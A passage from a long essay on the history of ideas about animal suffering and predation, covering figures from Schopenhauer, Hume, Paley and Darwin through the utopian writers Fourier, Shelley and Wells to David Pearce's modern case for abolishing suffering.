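Schopenhauer would not have accepted the 5 points a day, because he thought that pleasure is only the end of a pain or a want, while pain is positive, meaning that it makes itself felt. People notice the spot where a shoe pinches, he says, but not the health of their whole body. If he is right, the rabbit's quiet days add nothing to its total, which can never rise above zero. The fox's pleasure in its meal is likewise only the end of its hunger. Comparing the two animals would then be unnecessary to the argument, because pleasure could never outweigh pain.

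His own description of animals makes this hard to believe. In an older translation of the essay, in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer* (2004), he says that animals live almost entirely in the present, without dread of death or memory of how often they have suffered. They enjoy the moment placidly, and the pleasure comes to them "whole and unimpaired" because they have not used any of it up by looking forward to it. He concludes that they suffer less than people do and seem to have happier lives. This is much more cheerful than his chapter on the turtles, where animals spend their lives in want and fear. If a rabbit enjoys the sun on its back without having longed for it, any judgment of its life should include that pleasure.

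Schopenhauer had another reply that does not depend on the size of the totals. In the forty-sixth chapter of the second volume, he says that a thousand happy lives could never undo the anguish of a single one, and that the mere existence of evil is enough to show that the world should not exist. Simmons's *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain* takes the argument to be that a life is worth living only if it contains no uncompensated evil, and that every life contains some. Scholars disagree about why the good things in life cannot compensate for the bad. On the usual reading, they have no value at all. David Bather Woods thinks they may have some value, but not the kind that can make up for an evil.

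This argument would make the numbers irrelevant, since the rabbit's five bad minutes would count against its life however long it had lived. But a thorn in its foot would too, because, as Bather Woods points out, even one evil is enough for Schopenhauer. A forest without foxes would still have thorns and cold nights, so it would fail the same test. The argument therefore counts against all animal life and gives no special reason to object to predation. Its standard is also stricter than the one most people apply to their own lives, since they do not think a toothache has ruined their lives.

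The comparison works better against the narrower claim that the predator's satisfaction in a kill balances the victim's pain, though it does not answer someone who points to the victim's earlier life. It belongs with the first of two arguments that Simmons distinguishes in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*: Schopenhauer's case against optimism, which is mostly about the good and bad things a life contains, and his case for pessimism, which is about defects in the structure of life as a whole.

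In the same essay, Schopenhauer also argues against human paradises, saying that if every wish came true at once, people would die of boredom, hang themselves or start wars. But he thought wild animals do not get bored. By his own account, a country where deer had plenty to eat and nothing to fear would not go wrong in the way he expected a human utopia to.

### Compassion and the end of animals

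Schopenhauer's first remedy for suffering is compassion. Selfish people treat others as strangers because they believe that individuals are ultimately separate. Good people sense that the same will lives in everyone, which Schopenhauer expresses with a formula from the Upanishads, "This thou art". They feel the suffering of others almost as their own, and will not cause pain even to an animal. Schopenhauer himself was furious about caged birds and chained dogs. But a wild dog cannot learn compassion. Wicks, in *Schopenhauer and the insatiable will to live*, contrasts the tiger, which kills without any hint of compassion, with humans, who can deny their will and try to reduce suffering.

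Schopenhauer expects someone who takes the turtles' pain as his own to lose the desire to live. This goes further than chasing off the dogs, as Shabkar chased off the eagle. Schopenhauer compares life to a track of red-hot coals with a few cool places, on which everyone has to keep running. Most runners console themselves with the cool spot they are on or can see ahead. A person who sees that the separateness of individuals is an illusion finds himself everywhere on the track at once, and withdraws. Schopenhauer calls this withdrawal the denial of the will to live. It takes the form of chastity, poverty and fasting, and he thought Christian, Hindu and Buddhist saints had all practised it.

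In section 68 he considers what would happen if everyone were chaste. The human race would die out, and he assumes that the animals would vanish too, since they are weaker reflections of the same will, as twilight vanishes with full daylight. With nobody left to know anything, the rest of the world would then disappear, because "without a subject there is no object". He believes that nature depends on human beings for its salvation, and he interprets Paul's description of the groaning creation in Romans 8 this way. He also quotes a Buddhist story in which the future Buddha, leaving home, promises his horse that he will not forget it once he has reached the truth.

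Predation would end because the dogs and the turtles would both cease to exist, not because the dogs would learn to leave the turtles alone. Schopenhauer does not propose that anyone should kill the animals. He thinks they would disappear if people renounced their own desires.

Few readers accept this step, because it requires a great deal of metaphysics. It assumes that animals and humans are expressions of one will, so closely connected that the highest cannot end without the others ending too. It also assumes that giving up children weakens the will itself, rather than only reducing the number of people. Without these assumptions, human extinction would end the caging of birds, but the dogs of Java would go on eating turtles.

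Even someone who accepts that there is a single will has reason to doubt the conclusion. In section 28 Schopenhauer compares humanity to the top of a pyramid and to the blossoms of a tree, which need the leaves, branches and roots, but a tree can survive without its blossoms. The twilight image suggests the opposite, but twilight fades with daylight because both come from the sun, and in his theory animals come from the will, not from humanity.

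Schopenhauer also cannot use the end of all knowledge to explain why the animals disappear, because knowledge would end only after they had gone. He says in section 27 that the world as something perceived begins with the first animal that has a brain or something like one. A turtle is therefore a subject too, and the beach would still exist for turtles as long as any remained.

Animals also lived long before people did, and Schopenhauer knew of earlier animal populations. He could reply that time belongs only to appearances, so it does not matter which came first. He does say, on the same grounds, that earlier things adapted themselves to later ones. But a reader who thinks dinosaurs really existed without us has no reason to expect wild animals to need us now.

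In the 1851 essay, Schopenhauer says that one can justify human suffering from a very high standpoint, since it may lead a person to deny the will. Animals cannot deny the will, so this justification does not apply to them. He explains their pain only by the will's need to feed on itself, and leaves further speculation to the reader.

### Leopardi's starving lions

Giacomo Leopardi, an Italian poet whom Schopenhauer came to admire, had described a similar world without offering a way out. In his *Dialogue between Nature and an Icelander*, written in 1824, a man has spent his life running away from Nature. He has given up ambition, pleasure and company, hoping to avoid pain, but has met frost, fire, illness and wild beasts in every country. In the middle of Africa he meets a gigantic woman, who turns out to be Nature. She compares him to a squirrel that flees a rattlesnake and runs straight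 into its mouth.

The Icelander accuses Nature of being the enemy of every creature she has made. She replies that she never considered human happiness and would not notice if she wiped out the species. He objects that she ought at least to keep him from harm, since she brought him into the world without asking him, and he says the same for every living creature. She answers only that the world is a cycle of production and destruction and would fall apart if suffering ceased.

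This resembles the defence of predation as a way to keep nature in balance, but it does not satisfy the Icelander. He says that whatever is destroyed suffers, and that whatever lives off its destruction will suffer and be destroyed in turn. He asks whose pleasure or advantage the arrangement serves.

Before Nature can answer, two lions arrive, so weak with hunger that they can barely eat the Icelander. The meal keeps them alive only for the rest of that day, so Leopardi also shows how little the eater gains in Schopenhauer's comparison. He adds that some people deny this story and say that a sandstorm buried the Icelander and dried him into an excellent mummy, now in a European museum.

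## Darwin and the parasitic wasps

Leopardi's Icelander asked who benefits from a world of killing. In Britain, philosophers and clergymen had argued over much the same question for decades, because many of them believed that the design of living things proved that a good God exists. Charles Darwin found that argument conclusive as a young man, but later cited a family of parasitic wasps as evidence against it.

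### Hume's insects and Paley's hare

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the argument in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death. Philo, the sceptic among the three speakers, says that strong animals keep weak ones in constant terror. Weak animals torment strong ones in return, as insects do when they breed on an animal's body, and smaller insects torment those insects. Cleanthes, who defends the argument from design, replies that there are a hundred enjoyments for every vexation. Philo doubts this and says nobody could add up the pains and pleasures of all people and animals. But even if happiness exceeded misery, he says, a God of unlimited power and goodness would have allowed no misery at all.

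Later in the *Dialogues*, Philo suggests some improvements to nature. A drop in pleasure, instead of pain, could prompt thirsty animals to drink. A creator with limited power could also have made fewer animals and equipped each of them better for happiness. Philo concludes that the source of the world probably cares no more about good and ill than about heat and cold. His improvements would make predation less painful but would not end it, because a lion would still eat a gazelle that felt its pleasure drop and fled too slowly.

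In 1802, William Paley defended predation as a check on animal numbers. He admitted that animals eating one another was the chief case, if not the only one, in which anyone could question the usefulness of something God had plainly designed. He argued first that animals must die of illness, decay or violence. Old animals in the wild have nobody to feed them, so he thought a world without hunting would fill up with feeble, half-starved creatures. He added that hunting gives predators both an occupation and a pleasure. In his view, the hare has many enemies but is as playful as any other animal because it cannot reflect on its danger.

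Paley's main argument is that high fertility lets a species fill empty places quickly, and predators then remove the excess. A cod, for example, lays more eggs in a season than there were people in England. The most fertile species are also those in the most danger, so a butterfly lays six hundred eggs while an elephant has one calf.

The argument about old age does not justify the deaths of most young cod, which never get old. Many of them would starve if nothing ate them, but in Paley's view God also decided how many eggs a cod should lay. Smaller broods would have meant fewer early deaths, much as Hume's Philo had suggested. Paley can explain why high fertility is useful when a species has room to spread, but not why a cod needs millions of eggs when the sea is already full.

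### Inside the caterpillar

The Ichneumonidae are a family of wasps with about 25,000 named species, most of which feed as larvae on other insects or spiders. *Cotesia glomerata*, which attacks cabbage white caterpillars, belongs to a closely related family. Some ichneumons permanently paralyse their victim, and the larva feeds on it from outside. Darwin was thinking of those whose larvae grow inside a caterpillar that goes on living.

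In a typical species of this kind, the female finds a caterpillar partly by the smell of the leaves it has damaged. She pushes her egg-laying tube through its skin and lays an egg. Many species also inject virus-like particles that keep the caterpillar's blood cells from surrounding and smothering the egg. After a few days the larva hatches in the blood that fills the caterpillar's body. If the larva meets a rival, it may kill the other with its jaws. It then lives mainly on blood and fat, so the caterpillar can still crawl and eat. It eats the vital organs only near the end, because a caterpillar that died earlier would rot before the larva had finished growing. The larva then usually leaves the empty skin and spins a cocoon.

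It is uncertain whether the caterpillar feels any of this. In 1984 Craig Eisemann and colleagues argued that insects probably do not feel pain, since they put their full weight on a crushed foot and caterpillars keep feeding while the larvae of parasitic flies bore into them. Opinion has since shifted. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues judged six orders of insects by eight criteria for pain, such as whether nerves connect injury receptors to the brain and whether the animal weighs the risk of injury against a reward. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of the criteria. Caterpillars in their last larval stage met three or four, which the team counted as substantial evidence of pain. The team found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion.

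Browning and Veit are more cautious about young animals, because larvae with undeveloped nerves and sense organs may feel less than adults do. So the caterpillar may suffer for much of the time the wasp is inside it, or feel little or nothing.

### The letters to Gray and Hooker

Darwin mentioned these wasps in a letter to Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and devout Christian who was promoting *On the Origin of Species* in America. Darwin's letter *To Asa Gray 22 May [1860]* is mostly about royalties and hostile reviews. Darwin wrote that theology was always a painful subject for him and that he was bewildered. He had not meant to write as an atheist, but he could not see the signs of kindness that others saw on every side. He could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had created the Ichneumonidae on purpose to feed inside living caterpillars, or had meant cats to play with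 mice. Since he did not believe this, he saw no need to believe that God had designed the eye.

Darwin was using the caterpillar as a counterexample in an argument about God. Paley inferred a designer from the way organs suit their purposes, but a wasp's egg-laying tube suits its purpose as well as an eye does. If a good fit proves design, someone must have designed the wasp too. Darwin's main point in the passage is that if the wasp could arise without anyone intending it, so could the eye.

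Both of his examples involve more than one animal killing another for food. A cat that plays with a mouse prolongs its death for no obvious reason, and the wasp larva eats its victim alive. In a second letter, Darwin, in *To Asa Gray 3 July [1860]*, gives shooting a bird for food as an example of doing something on purpose, with no sign of regret. He then asks whether God intended a particular swallow to snap up a particular gnat at a particular instant. He thought not, just as he thought that God did not mean lightning to kill a good man under a tree. He uses the gnat's death as an example of an accident and does not call it cruel.

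He could not accept the opposite conclusion either, that everything was the result of "brute force". He was inclined to think that God had designed the laws of nature and left the details, good or bad, to what people call chance. This did not satisfy him, and he remarked that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. He had reason to be dissatisfied. He allowed that the creator might have foreseen every consequence of these laws, and a God who foresaw the wasps and made the laws anyway is not much easier to admire than one who designed the wasps directly. Gray objected to the same idea in an essay that year, calling it "at once superficial and contradictory" to suppose that God had designed living things only in general. By July, Darwin admitted that his mind was in a "simple muddle" about it.

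Another of his remarks on cruelty had even less to do with predation. Darwin, in *To J. D. Hooker 13 July [1856]*, tells his friend, the botanist Joseph Hooker, that a "Devil's chaplain" could fill a book with the workings of nature, which he calls "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low & horridly cruel". Cruelty comes last in his list, and he does not mention a victim. He had just asked whether comb jellies might take in sperm through their mouths with the seawater, and the reply reminded him of how much pollen plants waste.

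### Darwin's case for happiness

Darwin was more reassuring in print. The third chapter of *The Origin of Species* (1859) describes the struggle for existence, in which every kind of creature produces more young than can survive. Darwin ends the chapter by consoling readers that the struggle is not constant, that "no fear is felt", that most deaths are quick, and that healthy and happy animals survive and breed.

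The claim about fear is too strong. Browning and Veit accept that an animal running from a predator is extremely frightened, although they say this usually lasts only a minute or two. Like Paley, they doubt that prey live in constant dread. They argue that long-lasting stress harms an animal's body, so natural selection should keep it rare. A caterpillar with a wasp larva inside it also does not die quickly, and the survival of the happy is no consolation to the animals that die.

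Darwin argued more carefully in the autobiography he wrote for his family in 1876. Its full text, including the chapter on his religious belief, came out only in 1958. He judged that happiness "decidedly prevails" among creatures that can feel, though he admitted that this would be very difficult to prove. He reasoned that if the members of a species usually suffered to an extreme degree, they would neglect to breed.

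He also thought that pain helps an animal avoid sudden danger but, if prolonged, depresses it and makes it less active, whereas pleasure can continue harmlessly and encourages activity. Natural selection should therefore have produced animals that are guided from day to day by pleasure, such as that of eating or looking after their families, and suffer only occasionally. Darwin considered how an animal feels most of the time, while Schopenhauer had compared the feelings of two animals at the moment when one eats the other.

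This argument is reasonable for animals that live long enough to breed, because natural selection shapes a species through the animals that reproduce. It applies much less to the young that die within days, and in many species nearly all the young do. Darwin had stressed their numbers in the *Origin*, but he does not count them separately here.

Like Hume's Philo, Darwin held that suffering counts against a good and all-powerful God even if happiness exceeds it. Some people said that suffering improves human character, but Darwin replied that animals vastly outnumber people and gain no moral benefit from their pain. He asked what advantage there could be in "the sufferings of millions of the lower animals throughout almost endless time". He was not surprised that animals often suffer under natural selection, since it tends only to make species successful.

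### Wallace, Mill and Huxley

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that people greatly exaggerated the suffering in nature. Wallace (1910), in *Is Nature Cruel?*, says he is not aware that Darwin dealt with the question outside the *Origin*, although the letter about the wasps had been in print since 1887. Wallace argues that pain evolved because it was useful, so no animal feels more of it than it needs. He thinks pain would be no use to animals that breed very quickly, because they "exist to be devoured" and cannot prevent it. He concludes that insects, worms and nearly all sea animals simpler than fish feel little or no pain, and that some simple creatures may even find being eaten slightly pleasant. In his view, predators' teeth and claws reduce suffering by stopping wounded prey from escaping, since it would then suffer needlessly until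 it was caught again. He also dismisses Darwin's other example, the cat, because a well-fed house cat, unlike a wild carnivore, does not hunt from hunger.

Wallace had a point about usefulness, but he took it too far. A mouse needs to feel pain when it burns its foot or fights another mouse, and the same nerves do not stop working when a weasel catches it. His claim that some animals exist to be eaten comes from his belief that a supreme mind had planned evolution to produce humanity. It does not follow from natural selection, which cannot give a species a trait purely for the good of its predators. He also supported his case with racial claims about pain. For example, he took an Aboriginal Australian man's stillness under punishment as a sign that such people feel less, while admitting that nobody could tell what the man had felt.

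The philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted that nature is cruel but denied that people should imitate it. He wrote his essay *On Nature* before the *Origin* came out, though it was not published until 1874, the year after his death. In it he remarks that nature does every day nearly everything that people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another. He points out that if "nature" means everything that happens, people cannot help following it. If it means whatever happens without human action, following it would rule out ploughing, building and wearing clothes.

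Mill also used the argument from design against its defenders. He said that if anything in creation looks intentional, it is that a large share of animals should spend their lives tormenting and eating others. The Spectator, reviewing the essay in October 1874, took his main idea to be that a creator, if one exists, must be either limited in power or morally imperfect. Mill added that a perfectly good creator must have meant people to improve nature rather than copy it. This view permits more interference with nature than anything in Darwin's letters does. But Mill's examples are drained marshes, embankments and lightning rods, and he does not propose changing what predators eat.

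The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, agreed with Mill that nature is cruel. In an 1888 essay that Wallace quotes with disapproval, Huxley says that carnivores have tormented and devoured countless generations of plant-eaters. He adds that if our ears were sharp enough, we would hear groans like those at the gate of Dante's hell, and he concludes that what we call benevolence does not govern the world.

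Five years later, in a lecture at Oxford, Huxley called the struggle for existence part of the "cosmic process" and argued that moral progress depends on fighting it. The preface to his *Evolution and Ethics* says that our ethical nature came from this process but is necessarily opposed to it. The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that humanity might lose such a fight.

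Huxley was mainly concerned with how people treat one another. He argued that a society should help its weaker members instead of leaving them to struggle. When he describes people changing nature, he imagines English colonists in a place like Tasmania who clear the vegetation, kill or drive out as many of the animals as they need to, and bring in sheep and cattle. The colonists remove the animals for the benefit of their farms, and the native plant-eaters would be no safer than the carnivores.

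### Ng's model and its correction

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used evolutionary theory to examine whether wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. He treated enjoyment as a reward for doing what helps an animal to breed, and suffering as the penalty for failing. Both feelings use up an animal's resources, so natural selection should favour animals that get a strong incentive while using few resources. In most species far more young are born than can survive, so many more animals fail than succeed. Ng offered a proof that under reasonable conditions the average wild animal experiences more suffering than enjoyment, and called this the Buddhist Premise. He also thought it hard to imagine a good life for an animal that dies before it can mate.

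In 2019 Ng and another economist, Zach Groff, reported a mathematical mistake in the proof. When they corrected it, the model no longer supported either answer. Groff explains that the burden of suffering depends on how often it happens. If nearly all the young of a species fail, and failure brings severe suffering, nearly all of them bear that burden, so natural selection should make the suffering milder.

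A simplified version with invented numbers shows that either suffering or enjoyment can be greater in total. Suppose that 99 animals fail for each one that succeeds, and that natural selection keeps a fixed gap between how success and failure feel while using as little of the animals' bodily resources as possible. If a feeling that is twice as strong uses four times the resources, the most efficient arrangement gives the successful animal 99 units of enjoyment for every unit that each of the others suffers, so total suffering and total enjoyment are equal. If it uses eight times the resources, the successful animal gets only about 10 units, and there is ten times as much suffering as enjoyment. If it uses less than four times the resources, there is more enjoyment than suffering. The answer therefore depends on how much of an animal's bodily resources strong feelings use, which nobody has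 measured.

The corrected model gives some support to Wallace's idea that animals which breed very quickly feel less pain, without assuming that they exist to feed others. But it is only a model. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in the wild, replied to Groff online that he had always considered Ng's proof an extremely weak argument and would rather judge by watching how animals behave. He added that for him suffering will always dominate, because no amount of pleasure in other animals can outweigh unbearable suffering. That view is about how much suffering matters, so measuring how much there is could not change it.

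Browning and Veit complain that people still cite the 1995 result and largely ignore the correction. They also object to inferring the amount of suffering from the number of bad lives, because the few animals that survive live much longer. In an example they take from the philosopher Oscar Horta, a cod lays two million eggs, a tenth of them hatch, and each young fish has a tenth of an adult's capacity to feel and suffers for ten seconds before it dies, which adds up to about 2.3 days of suffering. Two fish survive for 16 years each. Even if the suffering is as intense as possible and the survivors' lives are barely pleasant, at 0.1 on a scale of 100, total pleasure exceeds total suffering.

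Browning and Veit put the margin at more than eight to one, but by their own figures it is about five to one. If each young fish suffered for a minute instead of ten seconds, suffering would predominate. They accept that other numbers can reverse the result, and they use the example only to show that a high death rate among the young does not settle the matter. Hume's Philo would have agreed that nobody can yet calculate the overall balance.

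### What Darwin hoped to change

Darwin thought animal suffering was bad, since he saw it as a reason to doubt that a good God designed the wasps. But a person can doubt that a good and all-powerful God made this world without thinking that people ought to remake it, since people lack such a God's power and knowledge. Darwin thought people knew very little. Just before the consoling end of his third chapter, he invites readers to imagine giving one species an advantage over another, and says that probably in no single case would they know what to do. He proposes no change to wasps or cats in either of his letters to Gray.

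Darwin's dismay was also tied to the idea of a designer. In his autobiography, he says that the presence of much suffering "agrees well" with natural selection, so the wasps no longer puzzled him once he stopped assuming a designer. Someone who wanted predation to end would still have objected, because the caterpillars were dying in the same way.

Darwin did campaign against harm that people caused to wild animals. In 1863 he and his wife Emma published an appeal against the steel traps that gamekeepers set for the predators of game birds. They asked readers to imagine the suffering of a cat caught all night with its leg crushed between iron teeth.

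## Reformed animals in utopian writing from Fourier to Wells

Darwin wanted gamekeepers to stop trapping predators cruelly, but he did not suggest changing how predators behave. Some utopian writers expected that behavior to change. In Isaiah, God makes the lion harmless and people only have to wait. Between 1808 and 1923, writers in France, Britain and the United States increasingly made human society responsible for this change.

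### Fourier's anti-lions

Charles Fourier (1772–1837), a French merchant's clerk, believed that he had done for society what Newton had done for gravity. He wanted people to leave their separate households for large communities, where their own passions would draw them to work. *The Social Destiny of Man, or Theory of the Four Movements* (first published in French in 1808) explains harmful animals as portraits of human passions. Fourier thought God knew that people would spend their first few thousand years in fraud and violence, and so created a great many tigers, rattlesnakes and bedbugs and very few useful animals to match. Maimonides and Edward Hicks took Isaiah's animals for kinds of people, but Fourier's portraits are living animals, which he expected to disappear when the people they portray improve.

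Fourier expected the earth itself to produce the replacements. He thought a planet is a living being of both sexes, which produces new species by joining a northern fluid with a southern one. He took the northern lights as a sign that the earth was eager to breed but could not. People first had to set up the new communities, farm the land as far as 60 degrees north and raise the world's population to two billion. A ring of light and heat would then form around the North Pole, warm the Arctic and turn the sea slightly sour, killing its monsters at once. "Amphibious servants" would replace them, pulling ships and helping with the fishing. In 1808 Fourier expected the new creations to begin about four centuries after society had changed, but ten years later he cut the wait to four years.

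In his later work, Fourier replaces the lion with an anti-lion that people can ride. *Bell 1968. Charles Fourier* (2020) reproduces a summary by the historian Frank Manuel, in which people ride anti-lions and anti-crocodiles over huge distances, an anti-whale moves sailing ships, and an anti-beaver handles the fishing. In Fourier's treatise of 1822, a rider who changes to fresh anti-lions along the road can leave Calais in the morning and have supper in Marseille.

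Plas (2025) explains in *Girafe, anti-girafe, contre-girafe. Le bestiaire utopiste des espèces possibles* that Fourier's God creates new species only as possibilities, which humans have to bring about. For Fourier, the giraffe represents truth, so in a dishonest society it is beautiful but useless. Once people learn to be truthful, they will get an anti-giraffe, a magnificent servant.

In Fourier's utopia, lions and other predators are replaced by new animals rather than changing their habits. Almost all the benefit goes to humans. The new animals carry people, pull their boats or lay eggs for them, and people still catch fish. Fourier mentions that sea monsters wage "implacable wars" only because these wars resemble human fury.

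### Shelley's lion and the force of custom

Percy Bysshe Shelley's *Queen Mab* (1813) follows Isaiah 11 closely but leaves out God. Oxford had expelled Shelley two years earlier over a pamphlet on atheism. A fairy queen shows a sleeping girl's spirit the past, present and future of the world. In the future described in the eighth canto, the polar ice has melted and the deserts have become cornfields. Where a tigress once fed lambs to her starving cubs, a small child shares breakfast with a basilisk, a snake that in legend kills with a glance. "The lion now forgets to thirst for blood", and it plays in the sun beside a young goat that is not afraid of it.

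Shelley attributes the change to "custom's force," which has given the lion the nature of a lamb. He seems to mean that gentle habits, kept up long enough, become part of an animal's nature, but he does not explain how a hungry lion would begin to form them. He connects the lion's improvement with that of humanity, which has freed itself from kings and priests.

One of Shelley's long prose notes to the poem, which he also published as a pamphlet, makes this harder to believe. In it he defends a plant diet for humans. He argues that meat cannot be their natural food because they have no claws to seize prey and no pointed teeth to tear it, and he blames meat for most human disease. By the same reasoning, a lion, which has both, ought to eat young goats. Shelley even lists the wolf among wild animals that never fall ill, so he apparently thought its diet suited it.

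Shelley's outcome is conversion, which benefits animals much more than Fourier's outcome does. Birds perch on children's hands, people no longer kill the lamb "that looks him in the face", and man is "an equal amidst equals". Even so, the kid and the lamb are livestock, and the birds have lost their fear of people, as in Ovid's golden age. Shelley also says humans notice the change more than any other creature does.

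### Gompertz's chain of killers

Lewis Gompertz, a London inventor who ate no meat, milk or eggs, asked what a person should do about predation in the world as it is. He helped found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824. His *Moral inquiries*, published the same year, presents the question as a dialogue between Y, who defends ordinary practice, and Z, who gives Gompertz's own views. Z says that, by the rules people apply among themselves, it appears wrong for animals to eat one another. He would try to stop an attack if he saw one, "though this might probably be wrong".

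Part of the difficulty comes from Gompertz's Theorem 5, under which C may kill A to stop A from unjustly killing B. Anyone who then tries to kill C is in the wrong, anyone who kills that attacker is in the right, and so on. By this rule a thrush does wrong when it eats a harmless snail, but a hawk that eats the thrush saves snails. The same hawk may also eat pigeons, which live mostly on seeds, so an observer would find it very hard to say whether the hawk was guilty.

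When Y asks whether killing one predator would save a thousand lives, Z thinks it safer not to interfere. He adds that the same principle would justify killing people, since they are predators too. This is consistent with his wish to stop attacks he sees, because a person can often drive off a predator without killing it.

Y then objects that whole species of carnivores would die out if they could not kill. Z replies that he does not see why a whole species of one animal matters more than an equal number of another. On this view, each tiger's death is still a loss, but the death of the last hundred tigers would be no worse than the death of any hundred deer. Z also doubts that all the carnivores would die, since wolves will live on carrion and vegetables when they have nothing else. He suggests that teeth and claws may have been meant for climbing and self-defence, and that carnivores have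 a taste for meat so that they can eat animals already dead. A wild cat, however, could not live this way for long unless it found a great deal of carrion.

Z also takes the interests of very small animals seriously. Y asks what a spider's web could be for if not catching insects. Z answers that it is just as hard to say why a fly should be alive if it was not intended to live, and that a spider may as well die of hunger as a fly of slaughter. His answer is less convincing when Y reminds him that a single cod is said to produce nine million eggs. Z suggests that perhaps only a certain number of beings can exist at once, and that new ones are born when there are vacancies, but he has no evidence for this.

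Gompertz's position could lead to converting wolves and removing stricter carnivores, though he planned neither. He was concerned for the animals themselves, including predators, though he thought an animal that lives by slaughter may deserve less consideration than a harmless one. Unlike Fourier and Shelley, he did not make any of this depend on a better society.

### Moore's criminal races

J. Howard Moore (1862–1916), who taught zoology at a Chicago high school, blamed predation on evolution. In *Better-World Philosophy* (1899) he argues that natural selection has made living beings far too selfish, and that carnivores are an extreme case. His ideal is a "Confederation of the Consciousnesses", which would include every being that can feel, but he cannot reconcile carnivorous species with it. In *The New Ethics* (1907) he calls carnivores "criminal" races, because they survive by destroying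 others.

Moore's argument suggests removing carnivores for the good of all the animals they eat. But "criminal" is a strange word for a tiger, since it cannot choose to live on anything else and Moore himself thought natural selection had made it selfish. In 1799 the English writer Edward Augustus Kendall had already called it absurd to hold a predator's supposed cruelty against it. Moore's carnivores are more like the Zoroastrian wolf, which is harmful from its origin and beyond reform, though Moore did not attribute their nature to an evil spirit.

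Many of Moore's contemporaries used the same word for people they considered dangerous by birth. The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso taught that some people were born criminals, throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and he wrote about the "crimes" of animals and even of insect-eating plants. Supporters of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children, put similar ideas into law. In 1907, the year *The New Ethics* was published, Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law, whose targets included "confirmed criminals". Moore's 1899 book has a chapter on "race culture", then a common term for improving the human stock.

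Concern for prey does not require any of this. Gompertz, who insisted on judging each animal by what it did, avoided it. The danger comes from judging whole kinds of creature by their use or harm to others, because a writer can easily judge kinds of people the same way. Fourier did so in 1808, when he complained that half the earth was overrun by "wild beasts, or, which is the same thing, by Savages".

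### Ritchie's blackbirds

David Ritchie aimed his mocking picture of humans killing or starving the carnivores mainly at Henry Salt, an English campaigner who had argued for animals' rights in 1892. Salt wanted people to leave wild animals alone unless they were dangerous. Ritchie replied that rights involve protection, so a society that gives rights to animals must defend the weak ones against the strong. If worms have rights, he argued, people ought to execute blackbirds and thrushes for eating them. Salt's supporters had no intention of doing this, so Ritchie thought their talk of rights was hypocritical. He believed that rights exist only among members of a human society, but that people should still be kind to animals.

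Ritchie makes the duty look absurd partly by choosing terrible ways to carry it out. If a worm has rights then so does a blackbird, and starving the blackbird would violate them. The American philosopher Tom Regan answered differently in 1983, arguing that animals cannot be held responsible for what they do, so a wolf that kills a sheep does not violate the sheep's rights, and people have no general duty to prevent it. But a wolf that attacks a child is not responsible either, and people plainly ought to help the child. Regan therefore needs some further difference between the child and the sheep.

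The English philosopher Stephen Clark took a position closer to Gompertz's in 1979. He argued that a duty to protect prey was not necessarily absurd, and that people might have one in principle even if they could seldom act on it. After Clark's reply, Ritchie still has a good objection to killing or starving predators, but not a proof that animals have no rights. The reply also raises the question of what people ought to do if they could ever change predators safely.

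### Wells's species on trial

H. G. Wells imagined people with that power in his novel *Men Like Gods* (1923), in which an English journalist named Barnstaple accidentally drives into a parallel world. Its inhabitants, the Utopians, have examined every species, asking what good it does, what harm it does, and what else might disappear along with it. Even when they decide to eliminate a species, they often keep a few specimens in isolation.

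In Wells's Utopia, the wolf and the hyena are gone. The house-fly was harder to eliminate; it took generations and meant rebuilding a large share of the planet's houses. The big cats survive as pets, combed and clean, "reduced to a milk dietary" and "be-catted". Swallows and flycatchers are now rare because insects are scarce, but the Utopians have spared enough insects to keep some of these birds alive.

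Wells's Utopians thus remove the wolf and convert the leopard, choosing between the two methods according to human comfort and taste. Swallows are predators too, but people enjoy watching them. The Utopians ask what use a fly is to them, whereas Gompertz asked why it should be alive if it was not intended to live. Wells had studied biology under Huxley, but he does not explain how a leopard could live on milk, and cow's milk contains very little taurine, which cats need. David Pearce has since suggested using gene editing to change the animal as well as its diet.

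The Utopians have applied much the same test to themselves. They control births, and Wells reports with approval that lazy and melancholy people have mostly died out and that there are no "really defective people" left. He had held such views since at least 1904, when Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", lectured on the subject in London. Wells replied that the way to improve humanity was to sterilize failures, not to breed from the most successful.

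Wells has his visitors from Earth raise the objections. They notice that swallows are scarce and worry about the balance of nature. Rupert Catskill, a warlike politician whom Wells based on Winston Churchill, argues that danger and struggle keep people strong, so a world without them must decay. He prefers the intensity of life on Earth, with all its misery, to the safety of Utopia. In reply, a Utopian says that nature is blind and has no concern for the creatures she produces, and that people have now "taken over the Old Lady's Estate". The Utopians still strive, but for knowledge and beauty instead of survival. Huxley had urged people to fight the cosmic process, and the Utopians believe that they have largely won.

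Catskill's warning soon seems more plausible than the Utopians expected. The visitors carry germs that Utopia wiped out long ago. The Utopians had not foreseen that eliminating these diseases would leave them without resistance, and an epidemic breaks out. They quarantine the visitors in an old castle on a crag, where Catskill plots to conquer the planet. His plot fails, and the Utopians control the epidemic.

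## Modern proposals to end predation: David Pearce and Jeff McMahan

Wells never explained how his Utopians got a leopard to live on milk. Among living philosophers, David Pearce has tried to work out how people could change predators in practice, and Jeff McMahan has argued that they would have a good reason to. Both mainly want to spare the prey, rather than protect travellers or shepherds, and both expect human beings to make the change.

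### The case against all suffering

In 1995 Pearce published *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto for suffering abolitionism, the view that biotechnology should end involuntary suffering in humans and every other animal that can feel. *The Abolitionist Project* (Pearce 2009) repeats the manifesto's prediction that the world's last unpleasant experience will occur on a precise date within the next thousand years.

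In the world Pearce imagines, animals would still have feelings, but their moods would vary between good and better. A drop in pleasure would warn them of danger as pain does now, much as Hume's Philo had suggested. *The End of Suffering*, in Philosophy Now, recounts that some nineteenth-century doctors thought labour pains were good for women. Pearce expects the belief that emotional pain is indispensable to sound just as quaint one day. The comparison overlooks the fact that animals cannot ask for relief as a woman in labour could ask for chloroform.

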